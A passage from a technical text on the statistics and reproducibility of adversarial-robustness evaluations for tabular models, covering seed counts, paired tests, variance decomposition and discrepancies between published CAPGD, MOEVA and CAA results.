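A rough model shows where that spread could come from. Suppose the network ranks each fraud near the top with probability 0.7 and far down the list otherwise. PR-AUC is then close to the share of frauds near the top, and with ten frauds its standard deviation is

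$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{10}} \approx 0.145 .$$

That would be more than half of the observed variance before we count any differences in training. The same calculation gives 0.047 with the 97 frauds in a fifth of the full dataset.

Three seeds also give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 1.19, and the upper end is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. The 95% interval for the mean is 0.683 ± 0.47.

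The attack lowered the mean to 0.598 ± 0.262. Comparing this drop of 0.085 with either standard deviation is too pessimistic, because each seed's scores before and after the attack come from the same network and test rows. What matters is the standard deviation of the three individual drops, which Zeng and colleagues don't publish. It can't be smaller than 0.262 − 0.189 = 0.073, the value if the two sets of scores were perfectly correlated. Even then, the test statistic would be

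$$t = \frac{0.085}{0.073/\sqrt{3}} \approx 2.0,$$

and with three seeds it has to exceed 4.3 for significance at the 5% level. So these results don't establish that the attack did any damage.

On Lending Club, by contrast, three seeds are enough, because the test set has about 5,400 defaults and the attack lowers the clean score by 0.203, while that score varies by only 0.003. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds may be too few for highly imbalanced data such as the card transactions. Using all the rows of the card data would probably help more than adding seeds, especially if every seed reshuffles the same 48 or so frauds.

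### Comparing two models on the same rows

Pairing also makes comparisons between models more precise. Suppose two networks face the same attack on the same 1,000 loans:

| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A survives** | 550 | 50 |
| **A fails** | 20 | 380 |

A's robust accuracy is 60% and B's is 57%. If the two scores came from separate samples of loans, the 95% margin on the difference would be 4.3 points, and a lead of 3 points would mean little. But 930 of the loans had the same outcome for both networks, so only the other 70 distinguish them. If $b$ loans survive only on A, $c$ survive only on B, and $n$ is the total, the standard error of the difference is

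$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,} = \frac{\sqrt{70-0.9}}{1000} \approx 0.8 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval is then 1.4 to 4.6 points in A's favour.

For scores with no simple formula, such as PR-AUC, the experimenter can use a bootstrap. They draw 1,000 loans at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping both networks' results for each loan together. They recalculate the difference, repeat this several thousand times, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. With card histories, they should draw customers with all their sequences, because sequences from one customer are related. A bootstrap can't make up for a test set with only ten frauds, since each redraw of ten contains only about 6.5 different ones on average.

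Both methods compare two particular trained networks. To compare model families, the experimenter has to retrain both networks on several splits and analyse the difference within each split. FraudBench allows this because all its models use the same split for a given seed.

Paired tests need results for individual records, which papers rarely publish. On He and colleagues' breast cancer data, the plain network classifies 111 of 114 unaltered records correctly and TabTransformer 103. An exact paired test gives a p-value between 0.008 and 0.057, depending on how many records both models got wrong, which can't be determined from the published accuracies.

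### How many seeds are enough

If model A beats model B on all three seeds, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, so three seeds are too few to reach the 5% level on this test. Five wins out of five give 0.0625, and six out of six give 0.031.

An experiment on protecting language models against harmful retraining shows how misleading one seed can be. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared two defences, with these harmfulness scores (lower is better):

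| Setting | Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

The main results used only the first of three seeds. RepNoise does better on that seed in both settings, while BECON does better on the other two. In the second setting, RepNoise still has a slightly better mean across the three seeds. Even with all three seeds, the comparison is inconclusive, since the 95% interval for BECON's average advantage at 20 epochs runs from −34 to +48.

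The number of seeds needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, $\Delta$, and the standard deviation $s$ of the paired differences. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level,

$$n \approx 7.85\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

With $s$ = 6 points and $\Delta$ = 5 points, the formula gives about 12 seeds, plus one or two because it slightly underestimates the number needed in small samples. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 71 seeds.

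Bouthillier and colleagues prefer to estimate the share of paired runs in which A beats B. They call A better if the bootstrap interval for this share lies entirely above 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75. In simulations with 50 runs, this test missed about 30% of meaningful improvements, while comparing single runs missed about 75%.

### Many comparisons, few datasets

TabularBench's five networks form ten pairs, so comparing every pair on each of five datasets takes 50 tests. If all the networks were equally robust and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.001 here. A model would then need to win on 11 seeds out of 11 to pass a sign test. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. It compares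 the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

Noise can also put a model at the top of a leaderboard. TabularBench trains 70 models per dataset. If 70 equally robust models each had independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would typically score nearly 5 points above their average, and most of that lead would disappear in a rerun.

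More seeds don't strengthen a claim about tabular data in general, because the sample size for that claim is the number of datasets. A model that wins on all five of TabularBench's datasets still gets a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about extra splits, which improve precision within a dataset but don't add datasets. It compares pretrained tabular models, without attacks, on 160 classification and 81 regression datasets. Every model gets the same rows and splits, and the bootstrap resamples whole datasets.

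### Dividing up the variation

When an experiment crosses datasets $d$, models $m$, attacks $a$ and seeds $s$, we can divide each score into parts:

$$y_{dmas} = \mu + D_d + M_m + A_a + (DM)_{dm} + (DA)_{da} + (MA)_{ma} + (DMA)_{dma} + e_{dmas}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $D_d$ is the dataset's average minus $\mu$. $M_m$ and $A_a$ are defined the same way for the model and the attack. The interaction terms are what remains after subtracting the simpler terms, and $e$ is the variation between seeds. Each term's share of the variation is its sum of squares over all runs divided by the total sum of squares.

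The CAPGD and MOEVA results of Simonetto and colleagues cover four datasets, five networks and two attacks, with an average robust accuracy of 46.0%. Botnet traffic averages 80.5%, so its dataset term is +34.5. STG averages 70.8%, so its network term is +24.8. Adding these up predicts 105.3% for STG on botnet traffic, but the actual figure is 95.3%, so the interaction is −10.0. Repeating this for all 40 results gives these shares:

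| Term | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 47.6% |
| Network | 23.0% |
| Attack | 0.8% |
| Dataset × network | 14.0% |
| Dataset × attack | 4.8% |
| Network × attack | 2.3% |
| Dataset × network × attack | 7.5% |

The choice of attack appears to matter little on average, but its interactions account for another 14.6%. Nearly all of that comes from botnet traffic, where MOEVA breaks two networks that CAPGD fails to break. Judging by the published margins, rerunning the attacks would add less than 0.1%. Random variation from training has no separate term because each network appears to have been trained once per dataset, so it is mostly included in the dataset × network share.

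The method predicts a score of 105.3%, but scores can't exceed 100%, so some of the interaction comes from the scale. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* by modelling the log-odds of success on each task.

Their paper, on leaderboards for AI agents, also uses the variances to predict how reliable a ranking would be under other designs. In a simplified form for models tested on $n_D$ datasets with $n_S$ seeds each,

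$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{DM}^2/n_D + \sigma_e^2/(n_D n_S)} .$$

Suppose the variances are 25 for models, 100 for the interaction between model and dataset, and 30 for seeds. Five datasets with three seeds each give a reliability of 0.53. Using 300 seeds per dataset raises it only to 0.56, while using 20 datasets with three seeds each raises it to 0.82. Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. Even unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks covered too few scaffolds (the software that lets a model act).

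These predictions need enough data to estimate the variances. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a reliability of 0.251 from five language models and four benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

### The cost of a full crossing

Zeng and colleagues publish run times for Square Attack. They give no unit, but seconds seem likely:

| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
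| Anonymised cards | 8.1 | 32.1 |
| IEEE-CIS | 29.5 | 623.4 |
| Lending Club | 29.2 | 540.3 |
| Sparkov | 52.7 | 369.8 |
| Total | 119.5 | 1,565.6 |

XGBoost takes 13 times as long overall. Crossing the four datasets and two models with five budgets and 20 seeds would take 800 runs and about 47 hours, 93% of it on XGBoost. On the full datasets instead of a tenth of the rows, it might take 20 days. Partial designs cost less but answer fewer questions:

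| Design | Runs | Hours | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | 800 | 47 | – |
| 20 seeds for the network, 5 for XGBoost | 500 | 14 | small differences between the models |
| Only one model for each combination of dataset and budget, alternating | 400 | about 23 | model effects separately from dataset × budget interactions |
| One change at a time from the network on Lending Club at ε = 0.1 | 180 | 4 | any interaction |

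Alternating looks fair because each model meets every dataset and every budget, but it can badly distort the result. The published figures for STG and TabNet on phishing and botnet data, under CAPGD and MOEVA, show by how much. Averaged over all eight combinations, STG leads by 47 points. Now suppose an experimenter had run only half of them:

| Half of the design | STG runs | TabNet runs | STG's lead |
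|---|---|---|---|
| First | phishing with MOEVA, botnet with CAPGD | phishing with CAPGD, botnet with MOEVA | 67 points |
| Second | phishing with CAPGD, botnet with MOEVA | phishing with MOEVA, botnet with CAPGD | 27 points |

Each half pairs both networks with both datasets and both attacks, yet each is off by 20 points. This error equals the dataset × attack interaction, and running more seeds would not reveal it.

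Using fewer seeds for the slow model is usually the safer way to save compute, because every combination still gets a result. Tuning the model once instead of before every run also saves time. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 21 hours for 100 runs when they tuned once and 1,070 hours when they retuned each time. An experimenter can also start with a few seeds for every combination and add more where two models are close, as long as the final test uses only the new seeds. Including the early results would bias the test, because they determined which pairs got more seeds.

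## Reproducing published results

Anyone who wants to reproduce an attack result can rerun the original code, write new code from the paper's description, or repeat the study on new data. A mismatch means something different in each case:

| Attempt | What a mismatch can point to | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original code on the same data | missing files, unrecorded settings, changed software, or a copying error in the paper | whether the code has a bug, since a rerun repeats it |
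| Write new code from the paper | an incomplete description, or a bug in either program | whether the result holds on other data |
| Repeat the study on new data | a result that depends on the original dataset | whether the original number was exactly right |

A published result can be correct even if it doesn't hold on new data. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, the adversarially trained RLN network catches 70.3% of Lending Club defaults before the attack and 63.0% after it. On HELOC, the home-equity data, its score on positive cases falls from 90.1% to 24.5%. The Lending Club result may be accurate, but it is a poor guide to how RLN will do on other datasets.

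The same number in two papers may come from a single measurement. TabularBench and the 2024 paper on the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) both report 20 of the same scores for networks with standard training, and 18 of them match to a tenth of a point. CAA makes random choices, so both papers almost certainly report the same runs. One of the two exceptions is the probable copying error in STG's intensive-care score, 50.3% instead of 63.8%. The study of pretrained models attacked STG again and got 63.6%, which supports the higher figure.

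That study isn't an independent check, though, because Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy co-wrote all these papers and the study reuses TabularBench's networks. A mistake in the shared code could affect every result in the same way.

### STG at 53.6% and 52.6%

With standard training, STG's robust accuracy on Lending Club is 53.6% in TabularBench and 52.6% in the study of pretrained models. The clean scores suggest that the researchers attacked the same networks but drew a new sample of loans. All five networks have the same clean scores in both papers on the phishing data, but on Lending Club all five differ, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. With two separate samples of about 1,000 defaulted loans each, the difference in robust accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points, so chance alone could explain the one-point gap.

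The attack seems to have changed a little as well. On the phishing data, every network's accuracy under CAPGD (the gradient half of CAA) is 1.1 to 1.9 points lower in the later study. On Lending Club, TabTransformer's accuracy under CAPGD rises from 27.1% in the earlier study to 36.9% in the later one, which is too large a difference for the sample to explain. CAA's final scores differ much less because MOEVA then succeeds on many of the records where CAPGD fails.

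### STG at 12.1% and 81.5%

With adversarial training, the gap is far larger. TabularBench's main results give STG 12.1% on Lending Club, while the introduction to the study of pretrained models gives 81.5%. The detailed results in TabularBench's appendix nearly explain this gap, because they include the networks that Simonetto and colleagues trained partly on synthetic loans. One of their generators is CTGAN, a pair of neural networks in which one produces synthetic records and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

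The study of pretrained models exists in two versions with different scores for the defended networks. Set beside TabularBench's results, they match up as follows (robust accuracy on Lending Club, in percent):

| Network | TabularBench, adversarial training | Study, current version | TabularBench, adversarial training and CTGAN | Study, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 63.0 | 63.0 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
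| STG | 12.1 | 13.4 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| TabTransformer | 70.3 | 69.9 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| VIME | 10.4 | 10.2 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| TabNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The earlier version almost certainly used the CTGAN networks for the first four rows. TabNet is the exception, since its clean score in that version, 67.5%, matches the undefended TabNet and not the CTGAN TabNet, which catches no defaults. The current version uses networks trained without synthetic loans, but its introduction still cites 81.5%. A checksum of each network's file would confirm the match.

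So 12.1% and 81.5% describe two different networks, and "STG with adversarial training" fits both. TabularBench's results for all four versions of STG show how much the synthetic loans matter. The last column follows from the published precision and recall:

| Training of STG | Defaults caught before attack | Defaults caught after attack | Share of all loans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.4% | 53.6% | 42% |
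| Standard, with CTGAN | 83.3% | 59.5% | 64% |
| Adversarial | 15.6% | 12.1% | 8% |
| Adversarial, with CTGAN | 82.0% | 81.2% | 63% |

Adversarial training lowers robust accuracy by 41.5 points to 12.1% without the synthetic loans, and raises it by 21.7 points to 81.2% with them. Much of the difference between the two results arises because the network trained with CTGAN's synthetic loans flags 63% of all loans, while the other flags 8%. The CTGAN network also still catches 99% of the defaults it detects when they are attacked, compared with 78% for the other.

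### A conclusion that changed between versions

The choice of comparison networks also changed the study's conclusion about pretrained models. In the earlier version, TabPFNv2 and TabICL with attacked rows in their context scored 19.5% and 37.2% on Lending Club, behind four of the five defended networks, and the study described them as uncompetitive. In the current version, they score 41.2% and 39.6%, ahead of three of the five, and the study describes them as on par with the other models.

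The new comparison networks are enough to explain the change in rank, although the defence also changed between versions. The earlier defence trained against CPGD, a weaker gradient attack, and the current one gets its best results by training against CAA. The old scores of 19.5% and 37.2% would also rank above three of the five networks in the current version, and the new scores would still rank below four of the five in the earlier one.

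The undefended pretrained models' scores changed too, while those of the other seven models stayed the same:

| Dataset | TabPFNv2, earlier | TabPFNv2, current | TabICL, earlier | TabICL, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 7.5 | 9.0 | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Phishing | 26.5 | 25.2 | 30.7 | 20.2 |
| Intensive care | 28.9 | 30.8 | 40.6 | 30.5 |

TabICL was more robust than TabPFNv2 on all three datasets in the study's earlier version, but it leads only on Lending Club in the current one. A better gradient attack may be part of the reason, since TabPFNv2's score under CAPGD on phishing data fell from 91.2% to 47.6%. That can't be the only change, because TabPFNv2's clean score on Lending Club also rose, from 55.2% to 59.7%. Anyone who cites the study should therefore state which version they used.

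### Two attacks called CAA

A paper that says it used CAA hasn't fully specified its attack, because the published descriptions from 2023 and 2024 differ:

| Step | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, in order | CPGD, CAPGD, MOEVA | CAPGD, MOEVA |
| Starting points for CAPGD | one | two, the original record and a random one |
| When CAPGD halves its step | returns to the best record so far | continues from the current record |
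| Final check of each record | wrong class, all constraints satisfied | the same, and within the budget |

The 2023 pseudocode has no final distance check, so a repair that pushed a record over the budget could still count as a success.

The results differ much more than this table would suggest. Both papers use an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, ten gradient steps and 100 generations of MOEVA. These are the robust accuracies, in percent, with the 2023 figure first:

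| Dataset | Network | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 21.8 → 91.9 | 19.3 → 10.9 | 18.2 → 18.2 | 8.8 → 8.9 |
| Phishing | RLN | 21.7 → 92.8 | 26.6 → 12.6 | 23.6 → 23.6 | 12.3 → 10.8 |
| Phishing | VIME | 54.7 → 90.7 | 58.2 → 56.3 | 56.5 → 56.5 | 49.2 → 49.5 |
| Lending Club | TabTransformer | 58.4 → 69.5 | 47.7 → 27.1 | 15.0 → 10.7 | 13.5 → 7.9 |
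| Lending Club | RLN | 1.9 → 68.3 | 26.5 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.1 → 0.0 |
| Lending Club | VIME | 13.7 → 67.0 | 36.9 → 2.6 | 26.9 → 24.1 | 6.6 → 2.4 |

In the phishing rows, the clean scores and the MOEVA scores are identical in both years, so the networks, records and constraints were almost certainly the same, and the other results differ because the gradient attacks changed.

This affects one of the main claims in Simonetto and colleagues' 2024 paper, that CAPGD lowers accuracy by up to 81 points more than the previous gradient attack, CPGD. That figure comes from TabTransformer on phishing data, where accuracy was 91.9% under CPGD and 10.9% under CAPGD. Measured against CPGD's 2023 score, the gap would be 10.9 points. CAPGD's 2024 scores are still better than CPGD's 2023 scores in five of the six rows, so it is probably the better attack, but by much less than the paper claims. In the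 2023 results, CPGD was the stronger of the two in four rows.

The printed formula for CPGD's step size is the same in both papers, but it fits the 2024 results better than the 2023 ones. Simonetto and colleagues scaled each gradient to length 1 in 2023, so under the formula ten steps can cover a distance of at most about 0.11 × 0.5 ≈ 0.056. In the 2024 paper, the full CAA with a budget of 0.25 still left TabTransformer at 31.5% on phishing data. It is hard to see how CPGD could have reached 21.8% with less than a quarter of that distance. The 2023 program probably took larger steps than the formula allows, and some of its records may have exceeded the budget.

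CAPGD's improvement is just as hard to explain. The second starting point does not seem to be the reason, because the 2024 paper also tested CAPGD with only one start. On Lending Club, VIME then scored 7.1% or 7.3%, depending on which start remained, far below the 36.9% from 2023.

### Details that a new implementation can get wrong

The text and formula in the 2024 CAPGD paper disagree about one condition for halving the step, so anyone reimplementing the attack has to choose between them. In the text, the condition holds when at least three-quarters of recent steps increased the attack's objective, while in the formula it holds when fewer than three-quarters did. The formula makes sense, because an attack should shorten its steps when it stops making progress, and following the text would shorten them while it was still making progress.

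Rounding is also easy to get wrong. The 2023 paper rounds whole-number columns back towards the original value. If an applicant has eight open accounts and the altered value is 8.6, it goes back to eight, whereas ordinary rounding would give nine. When the program rounds after every step, as in the 2023 procedure, the value can change only if a single step moves it by at least one whole account, so ten steps of 0.6 would leave it at eight.

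"Adversarial training" also needs to be specified. The 2023 paper trains its networks with a budget of 4/255 (about 0.016), while the study of pretrained models gives 0.3 as its budget for defences.

### Library defaults

Attack libraries add choices that a paper may not mention. The 2023 paper uses the default settings of TorchAttacks, a library of attacks for the PyTorch framework, but states only two of them: ten iterations and a single start. A later release of the library could change the others. In AttackBench's tests of image attacks, one attack's score varied by tens of points between libraries.

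Clipping can cause even larger errors on tabular data. Image attacks usually force every value into the range from 0 to 1, which is correct for pixels and for columns with min-max scaling. Suppose an experimenter runs such an attack on incomes standardised using a mean of $60,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000. An applicant who earns $48,000 has a standardised income of −0.4. Clipping changes this to 0, or $60,000, which is four times the change that a budget of 0.1 allows. An income of $150,000 becomes $90,000. The program may report these as successful attacks, even though they were caused by clipping rather than the gradient.

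An easy test is to run the library with a budget of zero. Every record should come back unchanged. If one doesn't, the library has clipped, rounded or repaired it, and the experimenter needs to know that.

### Could a stranger regenerate a table?

TabularBench comes close to making published results reproducible. According to the paper, the project releases its code, datasets and pretrained networks. A user can load a dataset and its constraints, load a network, and get the network's clean and robust accuracy with one command. This avoids retraining, the step most likely to produce a different network.

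The running times in the 2024 attack paper add up to about 21 minutes for CAA to attack all five networks on all four datasets once. Running five seeds would take under two hours on a machine similar to the paper's, which had 32 processor cores and 64 GB of memory.

The phishing results should be the easiest to reproduce, because their clean scores already agree across the papers. For Lending Club, anyone reproducing the results would also need the row numbers of the attacked loans. Without them, a score of 52.6% instead of 53.6% could be due to a different sample, different software or both.

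The number of networks is also worth checking, because the paper describes 70 pretrained networks for each of five datasets, but its appendix has robustness results for only 270 in total. The appendix leaves out the malware data, and its botnet results omit GOGGLE, one of the generators of synthetic records. That leaves 60 networks for botnet traffic and 70 for each of the other three datasets.

The study of pretrained models also has a public code repository, but repeating the whole study would take much longer. The researchers report 459 hours of GPU time, which they convert to 7.65 days by dividing by 60 instead of 24. The correct figure is about 19 days on one GPU, or about five days on the four GPUs they used. They estimate that the whole project, including failed runs, took about three times as much GPU time.

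### What to release

Most of the discrepancies above would take minutes to resolve if the right file were public:

| Release | What it should contain | Example of what it would resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | checksum and download date | whether two papers started from the same Lending Club file |
| Preprocessing code | every step from the raw file to the model's input, with the final column names | whether there are 28 columns or 47 |
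| Row numbers | training, validation and test rows, and the rows attacked | STG at 53.6% or 52.6% |
| Weights | one file per network, with a checksum and the full training recipe | STG at 12.1% or 81.5% |
| Constraint file | rules that a program can run, with tolerances and the list of mutable columns | whether a borderline record is valid |
| Attack settings | every value the program used, including defaults, seeds and library versions | why CPGD went from 21.8% to 91.9% |
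| Altered records | one for each attacked row and seed, including failures | whether the 2023 records stayed within the budget |
| Outcomes | scores before and after the attack, validity and distance for each record | STG at 50.3% or 63.8% |

The program should write the settings file itself while it runs. A list typed up afterwards records what the researchers meant to do, which may not be what the code did.

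A script can also produce every number in the paper from the outcomes. The 2024 attack paper gives CAA's largest gain over MOEVA as 21.9 points in the abstract and 21.7 in the main text. The error is harmless, but it is typical of copying numbers by hand.

Altered records take little space to store. A copy of 1,000 loans with 47 columns takes up about 376 kilobytes at eight bytes per value, so copies for 70 networks with five seeds each would need only about 130 megabytes. Some researchers already have the files because they saved their altered records for the transfer tests in the study of pretrained models.

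Privacy can be an obstacle to publishing altered records. The intensive-care data are under a restricted health-data licence, and an altered patient record is still very close to a real one. Researchers could instead publish the row numbers and the change to each column, so that only people with access to the original data could rebuild the records.

### Disputes that altered records can settle

Anyone with the original records, the altered records and the constraint file can measure the distance between each original and its altered version, check whether the altered records follow the rules, and see whether an attack changed a column that should have stayed fixed. They don't need to run the attack or load the model.

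In the CPGD dispute, for example, the phishing test set has about 1,430 malicious addresses, so a fall from 93.6% to 21.8% means the 2023 attack succeeded on roughly 1,000 of them. If the adversarial records are valid and within 0.5 of the originals, the 2024 version of CPGD was much weaker than it should have been. If many of them are further away, the 2023 scores were too low.

The same kind of file would show whether FraudBench's filter removed invalid records or restored the originals, because only removal would reduce the number of scored rows. An expert could also read a sample of the altered loans and notice impossible combinations that the constraint file allows. Rerunning the code would not reveal these.

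Altered records can't show that a network is robust, because a stronger attack might succeed where the original one failed. They also can't show how well a retrained network would resist attack, since an attack that fools one set of weights may not fool another. To test retrained networks, other researchers need the training code and enough computing time to run it with several seeds.
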